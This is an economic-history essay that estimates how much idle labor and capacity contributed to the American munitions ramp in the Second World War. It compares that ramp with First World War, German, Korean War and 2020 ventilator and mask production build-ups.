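One way to estimate what slack contributed is to see how much of the rise in munitions output came before slack ran out. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) values each year's munitions at August 1943 costs, so changes in price don't distort the comparison. Its series starts in 1941, but applying Tassava's indexes for aircraft, ships and other munitions backward from that year gives output of about $2 billion for 1939 and $3 billion for 1940.

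| Year | Munitions output (billions of dollars) | Increase over the previous year | Share of the whole increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | about 2 | – | – |
| 1940 | about 3 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 9% |
| 1942 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 39% |
| 1943 | 56.4 | 24.8 | 42% |
| 1944 | 61.3 | 4.9 | 8% |

Annual output rose by about $59 billion, and $53 billion of that, or 89 percent, came after 1941. By late 1941 the economy as a whole had returned to its potential output, according to Gordon and Krenn. Half of the increase came after 1942, when few people were still unemployed.

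Yearly averages make the break look sharper than it was, because factories were producing much more in December 1941 than in January. If the rate at the end of 1941 was halfway between the averages for 1941 and 1942, it was about $20 billion a year, and 30 percent of the increase had already happened. Early growth also looks more important on a logarithmic scale, where the quadrupling of output between 1939 and 1941 makes up about 42 percent of the thirtyfold rise.

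The timing of the growth only partly shows how much of it came from slack. Some of the growth before Pearl Harbor came from extensions that Britain and France had paid for, so not all of it was due to slack. Slack also contributed to later output. By the Board's figures, war construction in 1941 came to $4.9 billion, more than half the value of that year's munitions, and builders who had been unemployed in 1940 helped put up factories that made weapons in 1943, long after the slack had gone.

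*The Army Air Forces in World War II* concludes that the country could have produced more in 1944 if the forces had needed it, so the small increase that year doesn't mean the factories had reached their limit. The military had planned to buy $68.8 billion of munitions in 1944 but had cut the program to $62.1 billion by December.

Total industrial production grew mostly while there was still slack, whereas munitions production grew mostly afterward. Time reported that the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production in January 1943 was 89 percent above its prewar level but only 16 percent above January 1942. Production must therefore have been about 63 percent above the prewar level by January 1942 (1.89/1.16 ≈ 1.63), so about 70 percent of the increase had taken place by then. These figures are approximate because the index relied partly on hours worked. Much of the later growth in munitions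 must have come from factories, workers and materials that had been serving other customers.

### Which plants made the aircraft

For aircraft, the official history also shows what kinds of plants the output came from:

| Output | Made by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe weight, 1940–44 | New assembly plants, mostly in the Midwest | More than 35% |
| Airframe weight, 1940–44 | Twelve large prewar plants, greatly enlarged | More than half |
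| Engines, whole war | New plants | Most |
| Engine horsepower, 1940–45 | Car companies building other firms' designs under license | More than half |

The two airframe shares leave less than 15 percent for all other plants combined, including those of the smaller aircraft companies and the car plants that General Motors converted in New Jersey. Converted factories contributed more than this suggests, because the figures count a whole airframe as the output of the plant that assembled it, even if a car factory made the wings.

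The large share from prewar plants is not evidence of slack either, because these plants, such as Boeing's in Seattle and Douglas's in Santa Monica, expanded so much that they were partly new. The official history attributes most of the increase in output to plants and extensions built after 1939.

The older buildings had some spare capacity. In 1938 most aircraft plants ran little more than one shift, and the industry made fewer than 4,000 planes. By the summer of 1940 its maximum capacity was about 15,000 a year, although a similar estimate from a few months earlier was probably too high, according to the official history. The country made 96,359 planes in 1944, so the 1940 plants, running at their limit, would have supplied at most 16 percent of that.

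The share was even smaller by weight. According to the War Production Board, the United States made four times as many planes in 1944 as in the 18 months before 1942, and their airframes weighed ten times as much in total. The average airframe was therefore 2.5 times as heavy. If the 1940 plants had made 15,000 planes of the earlier average weight, they would have supplied only about 6 percent of 1944's airframe weight.

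Car companies made more than half of the engine horsepower, but many of their engines came from new or previously empty plants. Chevrolet, for example, built two new plants with government money. The car companies' share therefore doesn't measure how much horsepower came from converted car plants.

The car industry's early war work can also be mistaken for conversion. Car companies delivered $933 million of munitions in 1941, but 56 percent was motor vehicles and parts, which required little or no conversion. Aircraft engines and parts made up less than 20 percent. Most of the industry's aircraft work in 1940 came from Allison, a division of General Motors that already specialized in aircraft engines.

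According to the official history, the car industry contributed mainly managers and engineers, and to a lesser extent machinery and buildings. The managers and engineers already had jobs, so moving them to aircraft work was diversion. Ending car production also released a great deal of material. The industry estimated that in 1939 it had used 18 percent of the country's steel, half of its rubber and nearly 10 percent of its aluminum.

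### What the civilian economy gave up

The national accounts make it possible to apply the test for diversion, which is whether civilian output fell as war output rose. Tassava puts real gross national product at $88.6 billion in 1939. The Board's figures, also in 1939 prices, are $111 billion for 1941 and $135 billion for 1944. If war production was 2 percent of output in 1939, the changes were as follows (in billions of dollars):

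| | 1939 to 1941 | 1941 to 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | +22 | +24 |
| War output | +8 | +44 |
| Nonwar output | +14 | −20 |

Until 1941, the United States increased production for both military and civilian buyers. After that, growth in total output covered only $24 billion of the additional war output. The other $20 billion, or 45 percent, came from producing less for everyone else.

The answer is very different if the comparison starts in 1939. From 1939 to 1944, nonwar output fell by only about $6 billion, so growth covered nearly 90 percent of the additional war output. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* emphasizes this longer view and attributes the rapid growth to how depressed the economy was at the start. That is fair for the period as a whole, but it leaves out that nonwar output first rose by $14 billion and then fell by $20 billion.

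Consumers' total real spending fell by only 2 percent between 1941 and 1944, according to the Board's figures. Purchases of durable goods such as cars and refrigerators fell by 62 percent, while spending on food held steady and spending on services rose slightly.

Most of the sacrifice came from investment. Subtracting consumer spending from nonwar output leaves about $31 billion in 1941 and $13 billion in 1944 for private investment, ordinary government purchases and foreign trade. Higgs (1992), in *Wartime Prosperity?*, reports that real private investment fell by 64 percent between 1941 and 1943. He describes the result as "guns displacing both butter and churns". The country could do without new capital goods, the "churns", for a few years because it could keep using the ones it had.

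Materials also moved from civilian to military use. Munitions output rose sevenfold between 1941 and 1944, but refined copper output rose by only 1 percent. Steel output rose by 8 percent in the Board's figures and 15 percent in the index that Tassava reprints. By 1944 the military was taking 55 percent of carbon steel, 75 percent of alloy steel and 78 percent of aluminum. Employment in manufacturing, mining and construction rose by only 11 percent over the same three years.

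Output kept growing after the slack ran out. Early in 1943 Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, reported that there was no more slack in labor or materials. According to Time, this meant civilian production would "nosedive" as war production rose. Nonwar output fell by $6 billion that year, but consumer spending hardly changed and total output rose by $11 billion. New plants were opening, more people were taking jobs, and many were working longer hours. The average manufacturing workweek rose from 38.1 hours in 1940 to 45.2 hours in 1944. Part of the measured growth was military pay, which counts as output in the national accounts.

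### Rockoff's case that slack mattered mainly at the start

The economic historian Hugh Rockoff thinks the common view overstates the role of slack. *From Plowshares to Swords* (Rockoff 1995) argues for splitting the mobilization into two periods, because unemployed resources were important before the United States entered the war but relatively unimportant afterward. The munitions figures support this division, since output was still small when the country entered the war.

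In *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate Change*, Rockoff (2016) accepts that unemployed workers and idle capital contributed to the wartime increase in production, but considers their role "easily exaggerated". By Darby's measure, which does not count relief workers as unemployed, unemployment was already lower in 1941 than in 1954 or 1958, both ordinary postwar recession years.

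Rockoff also argues that slack could make conversion slower. In peacetime, a closed factory may be easier to switch to a new product because its owners have little to lose, while the owners of a busy factory have no reason to risk a profitable business. During the war, government contracts and tax rules removed much of that risk, and the government restricted or banned many civilian goods. Once owners were willing to convert, a busy factory had an advantage because it already had the managers and workers that the owner of a closed factory first had to find.

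Car executives made a similar argument before Pearl Harbor, saying they could convert quickly later if the government let them run at full civilian production in the meantime. Rockoff calls the argument self-serving "but not without logic". But it assumes that a busy factory can get new machines as soon as it stops its old work, and the shortage of toolmakers made that unlikely in 1941.

Rockoff doesn't compare conversion times for busy and closed factories, so his argument is plausible but unproven. It still weakens the assumption that an economy needs idle factories to convert quickly. The main obstacle in a busy economy may be getting owners to stop their current production, which a government can order.

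### Why the output figures are disputed

The size of the wartime boom depends heavily on how one measures it. Higgs compares several estimates of real gross national product, each set to 100 in 1939:

| Estimate | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, published 1975 | 125.9 | 161.0 | 172.5 |
| Commerce Department, published 1990 | 126.9 | 178.1 | 192.7 |
| Kuznets, revised | 121.8 | 132.5 | 135.8 |
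| Kuznets, peacetime definition | 121.7 | 117.6 | 122.1 |
| Higgs, without military spending | 119.4 | 102.2 | 105.4 |

The estimates are similar for 1941 but diverge afterward. Estimated growth from 1939 to 1944 ranges from 5 to 93 percent. The figures from Tassava and the Board imply 52 percent.

The disagreement is partly about how to measure prices. Economists calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, but most weapons had no market price, and many had not existed before the war. Munitions also became cheaper relative to other goods as manufacturers learned to make them. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounting, thought the Commerce Department had not allowed enough for this change in relative prices or for wartime inflation.

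Price controls made inflation hard to measure. Sellers could keep to the official price while lowering quality, and some goods moved to the black market. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz estimated that the official index understated prices by 7.7 percent in 1944. The official figures show little change in real consumption per person between 1941 and 1944, but Higgs, using Friedman and Schwartz's index, finds that it fell by about 6 percent between 1941 and 1943. Even Higgs's lower figure leaves out the time people spent in lines and the inconvenience of rationing.

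A deeper disagreement is over the purpose of output, which determines what to count. Kuznets's peacetime definition counts only goods for consumers and additions to capital, including military capital. Higgs leaves out all military spending because he regards it as the cost of protecting the economy, not as something people value for itself. By his measure, output was 14 percent lower in 1943 than in 1941.

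Higgs's series is therefore useful for showing what was left for civilians, but not how much factories could produce, because a tank uses steel and labor whether or not it makes anyone better off. Higgs objects to the standard figures even as a measure of production, because without free market prices there is no sound way to add tanks to loaves of bread. This is a serious problem for measuring national output, but it matters less for individual products, and Higgs himself calls the physical output of munitions "awesome".

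The Board's munitions series has a milder version of the same problem, since it adds up different weapons using costs from a single month. Output often grew fastest for the products whose costs fell fastest, so using 1941 costs throughout would probably make the increase look larger, with more of it coming after slack had run out.

### An estimate of slack's share

The ranges below are new calculations from the figures above, not published results from Rockoff, Higgs or another historian. They cover 1939 to 1944 and measure shares in dollars of annual output.

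For **total output, slack accounts for roughly 40 to 55 percent of the increase**. The estimate treats slack as the gap between actual and potential output at the start. Gordon and Krenn put output at 78 percent of potential in early 1939 and 83 percent in spring 1940, and the average for 1939 was probably somewhere in between. Closing the gap would have raised output by 20 to 28 percent, or $18 billion to $25 billion. Total output rose by $46 billion:

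18/46 ≈ 39 percent, and 25/46 ≈ 54 percent.

The rest of the increase came from a larger labor force, longer hours, new plant and changes in productivity. Slack's share depends on how much output grew, which is disputed. The same amount of slack accounts for only 22 to 30 percent of the increase if output grew by 93 percent, as in the 1990 Commerce Department series, but 57 to 79 percent if it grew by 36 percent, as in Kuznets's revised series.

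Slack accounts for roughly 10 to 30 percent of the increase in munitions production. The low figure assumes that slack produced all of the growth up to the 1941 average and none after it, which overstates slack's contribution in the early years and understates it in the later ones.

The high figure is based on people. Higgs shows that defense work, including military service, rose from 1.8 to 40.3 percent of the total labor force between the fiscal years 1940 and 1944. Unemployment fell from 15.7 to 1.3 percent, and all other employment from 82.4 to 58.4 percent. With a labor force that grew from about 56 million to 66 million, defense work gained some 26 million people:

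- about 8 million from unemployment
- about 10 million from growth in the labor force
- about 8 million from other jobs.

The unemployed therefore supplied about 31 percent of the people. Treating this as their share of munitions assumes that it doesn't matter who went into the army and who went into a factory, which is reasonable because each unemployed man the army drafted meant one fewer factory worker it had to draft. The estimate also assumes that the unemployed were as productive as everyone else and had machines and materials to work with, which probably makes it too high.

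A still more generous calculation, which gives an upper limit, assumes that all of the $18 billion to $25 billion of output from slack went to the war. War output, including military pay and construction, rose by about $52 billion, so slack would explain less than half of the increase (35 to 48 percent).

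## Twentieth-century ramps that began near full employment

If slack supplied at most about a third of the extra American munitions, a country with little slack should be able to ramp up almost as fast. Three cases offer a rough test: the United States in 1917 and 1918, Germany from 1939 to 1944, and the United States during the Korean War. At the start of each ramp, the government had some unemployed workers to draw on, but far fewer than Roosevelt had in 1939, when the official unemployment rate was 17.2 percent.

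### The United States in 1917 and 1918

American unemployment was 5.1 percent in 1916, the year before the country entered the First World War (Rockoff 2004, *Until it's Over, Over There*). It had been 7.9 percent in 1914, before the Allies' purchases of food and munitions ended a recession. By 1918 it was 1.4 percent, partly because the army had drafted many young men who would otherwise have been looking for a first job.

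The Allies' orders had therefore used up much of the slack before the United States declared war in April 1917, and had led companies to build many of the plants the country would need. Private employers outside farming added 2.5 million workers between 1914 and 1916, but only 790,000 in the next two years. Steel production was practically at its maximum by April 1917, and companies had brought their older equipment back into use. The government concentrated on current production because new plants might not have been ready before the war ended. Manufacturers kept their output of steel and other materials steady and turned more of it into munitions.

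Army and Navy spending rose from $477 million in 1916 to $8.6 billion in 1918, according to Rockoff's tables. Prices rose by 41 percent over the same period, so real spending grew about thirteenfold. In 1916 prices, military spending increased by $5.6 billion and total output by $3.6 billion. The other $2 billion, or 36 percent of the increase in military spending, must have come from producing less for everyone else. This estimate is rough because it uses a general price index and leaves out American loans to the Allies.

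Weapons arrived more slowly than the spending suggests. The next table compares total wartime output with output in the best month, usually October 1918:

| Product | Total output | Output in the best month | Best month's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles | 3,550,000 | 271,000 | 8% |
| Artillery units | 3,077 | 410 | 13% |
| Machine guns | 226,557 | 35,000 | 15% |
| Liberty aircraft engines | 13,574 | 3,850 | 28% |
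| De Havilland bombers | 3,227 | 1,100 | 34% |

Steady production over the 19 months of American involvement would have yielded about 5 percent of the total each month. The much higher shares for engines and bombers show that their production was still rising steeply when the war ended. The Allies supplied most of the artillery that American troops used in France, and American factories made fewer than a quarter of the planes that American pilots flew at the front.

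Gropman sees this dependence on French and British weapons as evidence of an inept mobilization. Rockoff blames the short time available, and the production figures support him. Eighteen months after entering the war, the United States was making 1,100 bombers a month. In the next war, none of the combat-aircraft plants that the government authorized after June 1940 had delivered a plane 18 months later, although millions of people were still unemployed. The planes of 1918 were much simpler, so this comparison doesn't prove that the earlier ramp was faster, but it provides no evidence that low unemployment slowed that ramp.

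The government paid for only 22 percent of the war with taxes and about 20 percent by creating money, and the cost of living rose by 32 percent between 1916 and 1918. In January 1918 industrial production fell sharply because the railroads could barely move coal. They were built to carry freight in all directions, but most of it was now going to a few East Coast ports. An early priority system made the congestion worse by giving preference to anything labeled as war goods, which left long lines of loaded cars with nobody to unload them.

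Government control of production probably contributed little to the ramp. Bernard Baruch took over the War Industries Board, which set priorities for industrial materials, only nine months before the armistice. The Board began controlling all steel five months before the armistice. According to Rockoff, production shifted rapidly to munitions mainly because of the money companies could earn from them.

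### Germany from 1939 to 1944

German unemployment fell from about 25 percent in 1932 to below 5 percent by 1937, as the Nazi government spent heavily on arms and construction. Much of the economy was already serving the military when the war began. In a chapter of *The Economics of the Second World War*, edited by Broadberry and Harrison (2020), the historian Richard Overy reports that Germany spent 19 percent of its national income on the military in 1938–39. By May 1939, 28 percent of manufacturing workers were filling orders for the armed forces.

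Output then grew slowly for two years and quickly for the next three. The figures come from Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*:

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft (thousands) | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns (thousands) | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Artillery and other guns (thousands) | 6 | 22 | 41 | 74 | 148 |
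| Munitions output per worker (1939 = 100) | 88 | 76 | 100 | 132 | 160 |

By 1941 almost everyone in Germany had a job, but output per munitions worker was a quarter lower than in 1939. Returning to the 1939 level would raise output by about a third (1/0.76 ≈ 1.32) without any more workers. An economy with low unemployment can therefore still have room to produce more with the people it already employs.

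### The dispute over the armaments miracle

Albert Speer became Germany's armaments minister in February 1942. By July 1944 his ministry's index of arms production had risen from 100 to 330. The traditional explanation of this "armaments miracle" is that he organized industry better. His ministry cut the number of weapon types, limited design changes, dropped unnecessary polishing and painting, and made companies share their methods. The government also switched to fixed prices from contracts that repaid a company's costs plus a percentage, which had rewarded high costs. Early estimates showed arms output tripling while the workforce grew by only 30 percent, which implies that output per worker rose by a factor of 2.3 (3/1.3).

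Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*, tested this account with the annual audits of seven companies that together represented about half of the aircraft industry. Aircraft made up about 40 percent of German arms production. The audits contradict the traditional story in several ways:

- The companies' plant and equipment grew by 18 percent a year before 1941 and their manual workforce by almost 25 percent, and both continued to grow afterward.
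- Output per worker grew by about 17 percent a year in 1938 and 1939, 9 percent in 1940 and 6 percent in 1941, but by less than 4 percent a year in 1942 and 1943.
- Aircraft makers had been working under fixed-price contracts since 1937.

These companies mainly built the Ju 88 bomber. Three of them needed an average of 100,000 hours of work per plane in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941. Junkers, which had designed the plane, needed only about 7,000 by 1943. Much of the learning that reduced these hours therefore happened before Speer took office. Individual workers can't have been its main source, because Junkers lost between a fifth and a third of its staff each year. Budraß and colleagues think that managers learned how to organize production, for example by introducing assembly lines.

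They also found that the ministry's index exaggerates the growth. Output was unusually low in its base period, January and February 1942. The index includes weapons from occupied countries, including Poland, where production nearly quadrupled in a little over two years. It also includes old aircraft that companies had only repaired.

Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, revised the figures for the whole arms industry and found no break in the trend in 1942. Only 1941 stands out, because both output and output per worker fell. They suggest that this happened because companies were still adjusting to new equipment and suppliers. On this view, the investment that reduced output in 1941 contributed to its later growth.

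Tooze (2006) makes a similar argument about 1944 in *Disintegration*, a chapter of *The Wages of Destruction*. Arms output had stagnated since mid-1943, then rose by almost half between February and July 1944. Aircraft accounted for two-thirds of that rise, which Speer's ministry credited to its new Fighter Staff. But even a simple fighter took six months to make, so the full effect of the staff's work could not appear before August. The Air Ministry had already expanded engine production and obtained 560,000 more workers during 1943. The Fighter Staff did help by bringing in more materials and labor. Speer told journalists that it had also transferred capacity from tank production, a diversion within the arms industry.

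Overy agrees that Germany invested heavily before 1942, but thinks companies could have produced much more with what they had if the military had interfered less and accepted mass production. He points out that Britain, with a smaller economy, outproduced Germany in almost every major type of weapon between 1939 and 1942.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The audits are strong evidence that Speer did not cause most of the later growth in aircraft production, but they can't show that Germany used its resources well in 1940 and 1941. Harrison's comparison with the Soviet Union supports Overy on that point. The two countries' industrial workforces were similar in size, and Soviet industry was less productive before the war. Yet in 1942 the Soviet Union made almost twice as many combat aircraft and four times as many tanks. Harrison attributes the difference mainly to mass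 production. In January 1944 German companies were still making 42 types of aircraft, compared with 18 in the Soviet Union.

The audits also undermine Gropman's view that Germany got more weapons mainly from its existing factories. Aircraft companies enlarged their plants and leased others, many from the state. Some companies in other industries also converted to aircraft work. The carmaker Opel took over engine mountings for the Ju 88, and a metalware company took over tail units. Streb and Vonyó (2014) point out that converting consumer-goods factories had considerable short-run costs. Even changing from one aircraft to another could reduce productivity. Output per worker fell at Heinkel's Oranienburg plant when it switched from complete bombers to Ju 88 wings in 1940, and again when it switched to another bomber in 1942.

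### Forced labor in place of the unemployed

German arms manufacturers often had too few workers to run their machines for a second shift. The armed forces had drafted 5.6 million Germans by 1940 and 12.4 million by 1944. Junkers lengthened its average work week from 53 hours in 1938–39 to 58 in 1940–41, but longer hours could not make up for the millions of people drafted.

The German regime filled the gap largely with forced labor. According to Harrison, half a million foreign workers and prisoners of war worked in German war production in 1941 and 3.5 million in 1944, when they made up a third of the munitions workforce. Without them, Germany would have had to give up much of its 1944 output or take millions of Germans from the army and other work.

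At Heinkel's Oranienburg plant, concentration camp prisoners made up 11 percent of manual workers in September 1942 and 53 percent in March 1944. Most other aircraft companies relied more on foreign civilians, who made up over a third of Junkers' staff. By the summer of 1944, about 35 percent of the output credited to Messerschmitt's Regensburg plant came from SS subcontractors using camp labor. At least 20,000 people died at Flossenbürg, one of the camps involved, and at its subcamps.

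Tooze writes that the Fighter Staff imposed a 72-hour week and planned to use Jews deported from Hungary as forced laborers. At Auschwitz, the SS selected some for work and murdered most of the others. Of the roughly 509,000 Jews deported from Hungary, little more than 120,000 survived the war as forced laborers. The German ramp therefore doesn't show how fast a fully employed economy can expand with workers who are free to leave.

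Some of the resources for the ramp also came from German civilians, whose consumption per person fell by a quarter between 1938 and 1942, compared with 13 percent in Britain. In another chapter of the volume by Broadberry and Harrison, Hein Klemann argues that the economies of the occupied countries were together about twice as large as Germany's but covered less than 30 percent of its war spending.

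### The Korean War and the standby plants

The United States had slightly more slack when the Korean War began in June 1950. Unemployment had reached almost 8 percent in the recession of 1949, according to the Cato Institute. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put average unemployment at 5.3 percent in 1950, about the same as in 1916, and at 3.3 percent in 1951.

The government had also kept an unusual reserve of 440 closed factories and shipyards from the Second World War, worth $7.5 billion, for future use. By May 1951, 344 of them were back in production or about to be, according to Time's *Mobilization* (1951). They included 15 of the 17 aluminum plants, 46 of the 54 gun and ammunition plants, and 60 of the 77 shipyards.

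A standby plant already has a building and many suitable machines, so the operator mainly has to repair the equipment, hire workers and obtain materials. At Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, a renovated ammunition facility could produce 600,000 rounds a month by June 1951, according to the U.S. Army's *Redstone Arsenal AMMO Production in the Korean War Era*. The arsenal brought four more lines back into use by the end of July.

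These plants had been expensive to build during the previous war, so their quick return supports keeping spare capacity but doesn't show how fast a country can build it. Reopening them was also not enough to meet the government's goals of 1.5 million tons of aluminum a year, about twice the capacity before the war, and an additional million barrels a day of oil refining.

George Marshall, the defense secretary, chose to spread the build-up over three years. Time reported that the plan was to spend about $130 billion, run production lines at full speed until mid-1953, and then reduce output to a level the country could maintain. Military orders rose from about $1.8 billion a month in the first six months of the war to about $5 billion a month later. These figures don't show how quickly arms production grew, because complex weapons might arrive a year or more after the government ordered them.

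Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric, ran the Office of Defense Mobilization. He wanted to add military production to the civilian economy instead of replacing large parts of it, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. His office set up 19 agencies, including some to control prices and wages. But copper, steel and other metals were scarce, so civilian manufacturers had to use less of them.

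### The car-industry layoffs

Car companies lost materials before they had enough military work to replace car production. In early 1952, Time reported that cutbacks had put 125,000 people out of work in the Detroit area. The government planned to cut output from 1 million cars in the first quarter to 800,000 in the second, and to provide only enough copper for 640,000. Company and union officials warned that this would double unemployment in the industry. Some defense orders had not arrived yet, and companies were doing much of their defense work outside Detroit.

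In this dispute, Walter Reuther was on the same side as Charles Wilson of General Motors, his opponent in the 1942 debate. Reuther wanted the industry to keep making a million cars a quarter until the fall, when he expected there to be enough military work. His proposal would have kept people employed during the changeover, but it would have used metal that other factories needed immediately. Manly Fleischmann, who ran defense production, told the industry that "the choice is between autos and ammunition."

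Both sides were partly right. If copper is the scarcest input, cutting car production can raise ammunition output even if some car workers lose their jobs. But the layoffs bore out Leon Henderson's warning during the 1941 aluminum shortage. Diverting materials can create unemployment, even in an economy that had very little, when the materials shift to new uses faster than workers shift to new jobs.

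### How much slower the low-slack ramps were

Harrison provides the most systematic comparison of wartime ramps. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the growth of war production in each country:

y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt))

Here y is output as a fraction of its wartime peak, t is time in years, k is the ceiling that output approaches, and a fixes the timing of the curve. The coefficient b is negative, and a larger absolute value means a faster rise. The time needed to go from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling is 2 ln 9/|b|, or about 4.4/|b|. Applying that formula to Harrison's coefficients gives the following times:

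| Ramp | Coefficient b | Years from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Second World War | −1.80 | 2.4 |
| Britain, First World War | −1.56 | 2.8 |
| Soviet Union, Second World War | −1.32 | 3.3 |
| Britain, Second World War | −1.01 | 4.4 |

The Soviet Union is the most useful comparison because Harrison finds no visible unemployment there in 1940. Its ramp took 37 percent longer than the American one, but the country was also fighting off an invasion that had overrun many of its factories, so lack of slack can't explain the whole difference. Harrison also considers the differences between these four ramps small.

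German production doesn't fit the curve well, but the two build-ups can be compared at a similar stage. American munitions output was roughly $20 billion a year at the end of 1941 and tripled in about two years. By Speer's index, German output took about 29 months to triple, from February 1942 to mid-1944. That is about a fifth longer, and the true gap was probably wider because the index exaggerates German growth. Germany had invested heavily before 1942 and used forced labor, while Allied bombing held its output back.

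The American ramp of 1917 and 1918 was not clearly slower than ramps that began with more slack. Army and Navy spending rose from 1 to 12 percent of national output in two years, or more than 5 percentage points a year. War output rose by only about 3.5 points a year between 1939 and 1941, when the country had far more slack but was still at peace. It rose by about 10 points a year between 1941 and 1944, when there was little slack left. The government's urgency in seeking weapons seems to have mattered more than the level of unemployment.

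These comparisons suggest that low slack adds between nothing and about 40 percent to the time the United States needed in the Second World War. For a ramp of two and a half years, that would mean up to another year. The range is only a rough guide because the countries differed in many other ways. The First World War ended before American production peaked, and the Allies had already paid for much of the expansion. Evidence from the Korean War doesn't narrow the range because the government chose a slower pace and began with hundreds of ready-made plants.

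## Conversion and new plants in emergencies since 2020

Since 2020, governments have tried to raise output quickly in two emergencies, one that began with plenty of economic slack and one with very little. The coronavirus pandemic closed factories across the United States and pushed unemployment to 14.8 percent in April 2020, close to the 1940 average. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and the United States began sending Ukraine large numbers of artillery shells, American unemployment was below 4 percent.

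General Motors delivered its first ventilators after a month, while a new shell plant in Texas had delivered nothing usable after more than three years. The large differences in products and machines explain more of this gap than the difference in labor market slack does.

### Ventilators from car-parts plants

American companies normally make about 29,000 ventilators a year (Associated Press, in the Southeast Missourian). In March 2020 the national stockpile had only about 16,660 ready (Associated Press, *120,000 ventilators ready if needed, orders for canceled*). Over the next two months the Department of Health and Human Services ordered about 198,000 more for nearly $2.9 billion (HHS Office of Inspector General, *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*).

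General Motors agreed to build a ventilator that Ventec Life Systems, a small manufacturer near Seattle, had already developed. General Motors (2020) dates the companies' first talks to March 17 and 18. According to a timeline in 92.7 The Rock's *Ventilators Made By GM In Kokomo Are Being Delivered To Hospitals*, GM turned to its suppliers on March 20 and had a plan for obtaining every part within 72 hours. Crews began preparing an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, on March 25, two weeks before the government signed a contract for 30,000 machines. The first ventilators reached hospitals in mid-April.

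Spare capacity helped GM. The Kokomo plant was idle, and GM recalled hundreds of laid-off workers, according to Jones Day's *GM partners with Ventec to manufacture ventilators in response to coronavirus pandemic* (2020), a note from the company's law firm. GM expected the team to grow to more than 1,000, including new hires from the area. It delivered the last of the 30,000 ventilators on August 31, on schedule.

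On March 30, 2020, Ford promised to build 50,000 ventilators within 100 days with GE Healthcare (Ford, 2020). It chose a simple design, licensed from the Florida company Airon, that runs on air pressure and needs no electricity. Airon was making three a day. Ford planned to make 7,200 a week, more than 300 times Airon's rate, with 500 paid volunteers working three shifts at a components plant near Ypsilanti, Michigan, according to Police Magazine.

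Ford had made fewer than half of its ventilators by the mid-July deadline. Nobody had produced the design on this scale before, so the companies needed new suppliers for about a third of the parts, according to a Washington Post story in the Press Herald. The last ventilator left the plant on August 28, 151 days after the announcement. About 1,100 employees took part, according to The Henry Ford's *pNeuton Model A-E Pneumatic Ventilator, Signed by Rawsonville Components Plant Employees, 2020*.

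Bloomberg Law's *Ford Ends Ventilator Production After Making 50,000 for U.S* (2020) reports that the plant had already gone back to making car parts in May. More than half of Ford's ventilators therefore came from a factory that was also doing its usual work. Idle space and workers made the project easier to start, but it was small enough to continue without them.

Philips, an established ventilator maker, raised its output from about 500 ventilators a week before the pandemic to 4,000 a week in July by adding shifts, workers and production lines at its existing sites. By comparison, GM averaged about 1,500 a week and Ford about 2,700. Philips's figure is a peak rate rather than an average, but its ventilators were complicated, with more than 650 components. Expanding an experienced manufacturer's plants thus yielded about as many ventilators as converting a carmaker's.

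Almost all of these ventilators came too late for the emergency that prompted them. Forecasters expected the country to need 32,000 at the peak in mid-April, when GM was delivering its first few and Ford had not started. Marcus Schabacker, the head of a medical-safety organization, told Fortune that spring that the effort was too late and that hospitals also lacked trained staff. By August the government had handed out 15,057 ventilators, fewer than the stockpile had held in March, and had 95,713 in storage. Doctors had learned to treat many patients without ventilators. In September the government canceled some of the remaining orders.

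Peter Navarro, the White House adviser who coordinated the program, argued that it was better to have too many ventilators than too few. That is a reasonable defense of the orders as insurance, since nobody knew in March how the epidemic would develop. But even a one-month conversion was too slow for a peak four weeks away.

### Masks and the machines that make them

China's mask production grew much faster. Daily capacity rose from 21 million masks on February 1, 2020, to 116 million on February 29, according to Gan's *How China tackled history's biggest mask shortage*, which relies on the state news agency Xinhua. Gereffi (2020) gives a larger increase, from 10 million to 115 million a day, because he compares output rather than capacity.

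Together, the two sets of figures allow a rough estimate of how much slack contributed. At the start of February, during the Lunar New Year shutdown and the first lockdowns, factories were making about 10 million of the 21 million masks they could have made. Full use of those factories would have raised output by a factor of 2.1, and additional capacity raised it by another 5.5:

2.1 × 5.5 ≈ 11.5.

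On a logarithmic scale, idle capacity accounts for about 30 percent of the increase and added capacity for 70 percent. This estimate assumes that both sources counted the same kinds of masks and that the plants were running at full capacity by the end of the month.

Much of the added capacity came from companies that had never made masks, including underwear makers and shipbuilders. The largest was BYD, a maker of electric cars and batteries in Shenzhen. It couldn't buy mask machines during the epidemic, and each normally took 40 days to build, so it made its own. China Daily reported that BYD's engineers produced more than 400 drawings in three days and built working machines from them in another seven. BYD itself made 90 percent of the roughly 1,300 parts in each machine.

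BYD made its first masks on February 17, 2020. Within about a month it had 100 lines, each making 50,000 masks a day. More than 600 people worked in a building recently used for electronics, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Car Maker BYD Starts Engine on Mask Production* (2020). BYD later had 1,800 lines and could make 100 million masks a day, according to OMRON, which supplied automation equipment.

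BYD's ability to make machines mattered more than its building. American carmakers in 1941 had to wait for outside toolmakers with long backlogs, while BYD had its own machining centers and a team that designed production equipment. By its own account, BYD was eventually making more than a dozen mask machines a day. This approach works for few products, because most need machines that are much harder to build.

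Extra mask machines could not supply the filter fabric. This fabric is a web of very fine plastic fibers made on specialized equipment, so a workshop that folds and welds fabric can't easily produce it. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the price of mask fabric had risen from 10,000 to 480,000 yuan a tonne. One manufacturer brought in a mask machine piece by piece because the provincial border was closed, then paid more than ten times the usual rate for an expert to test it.

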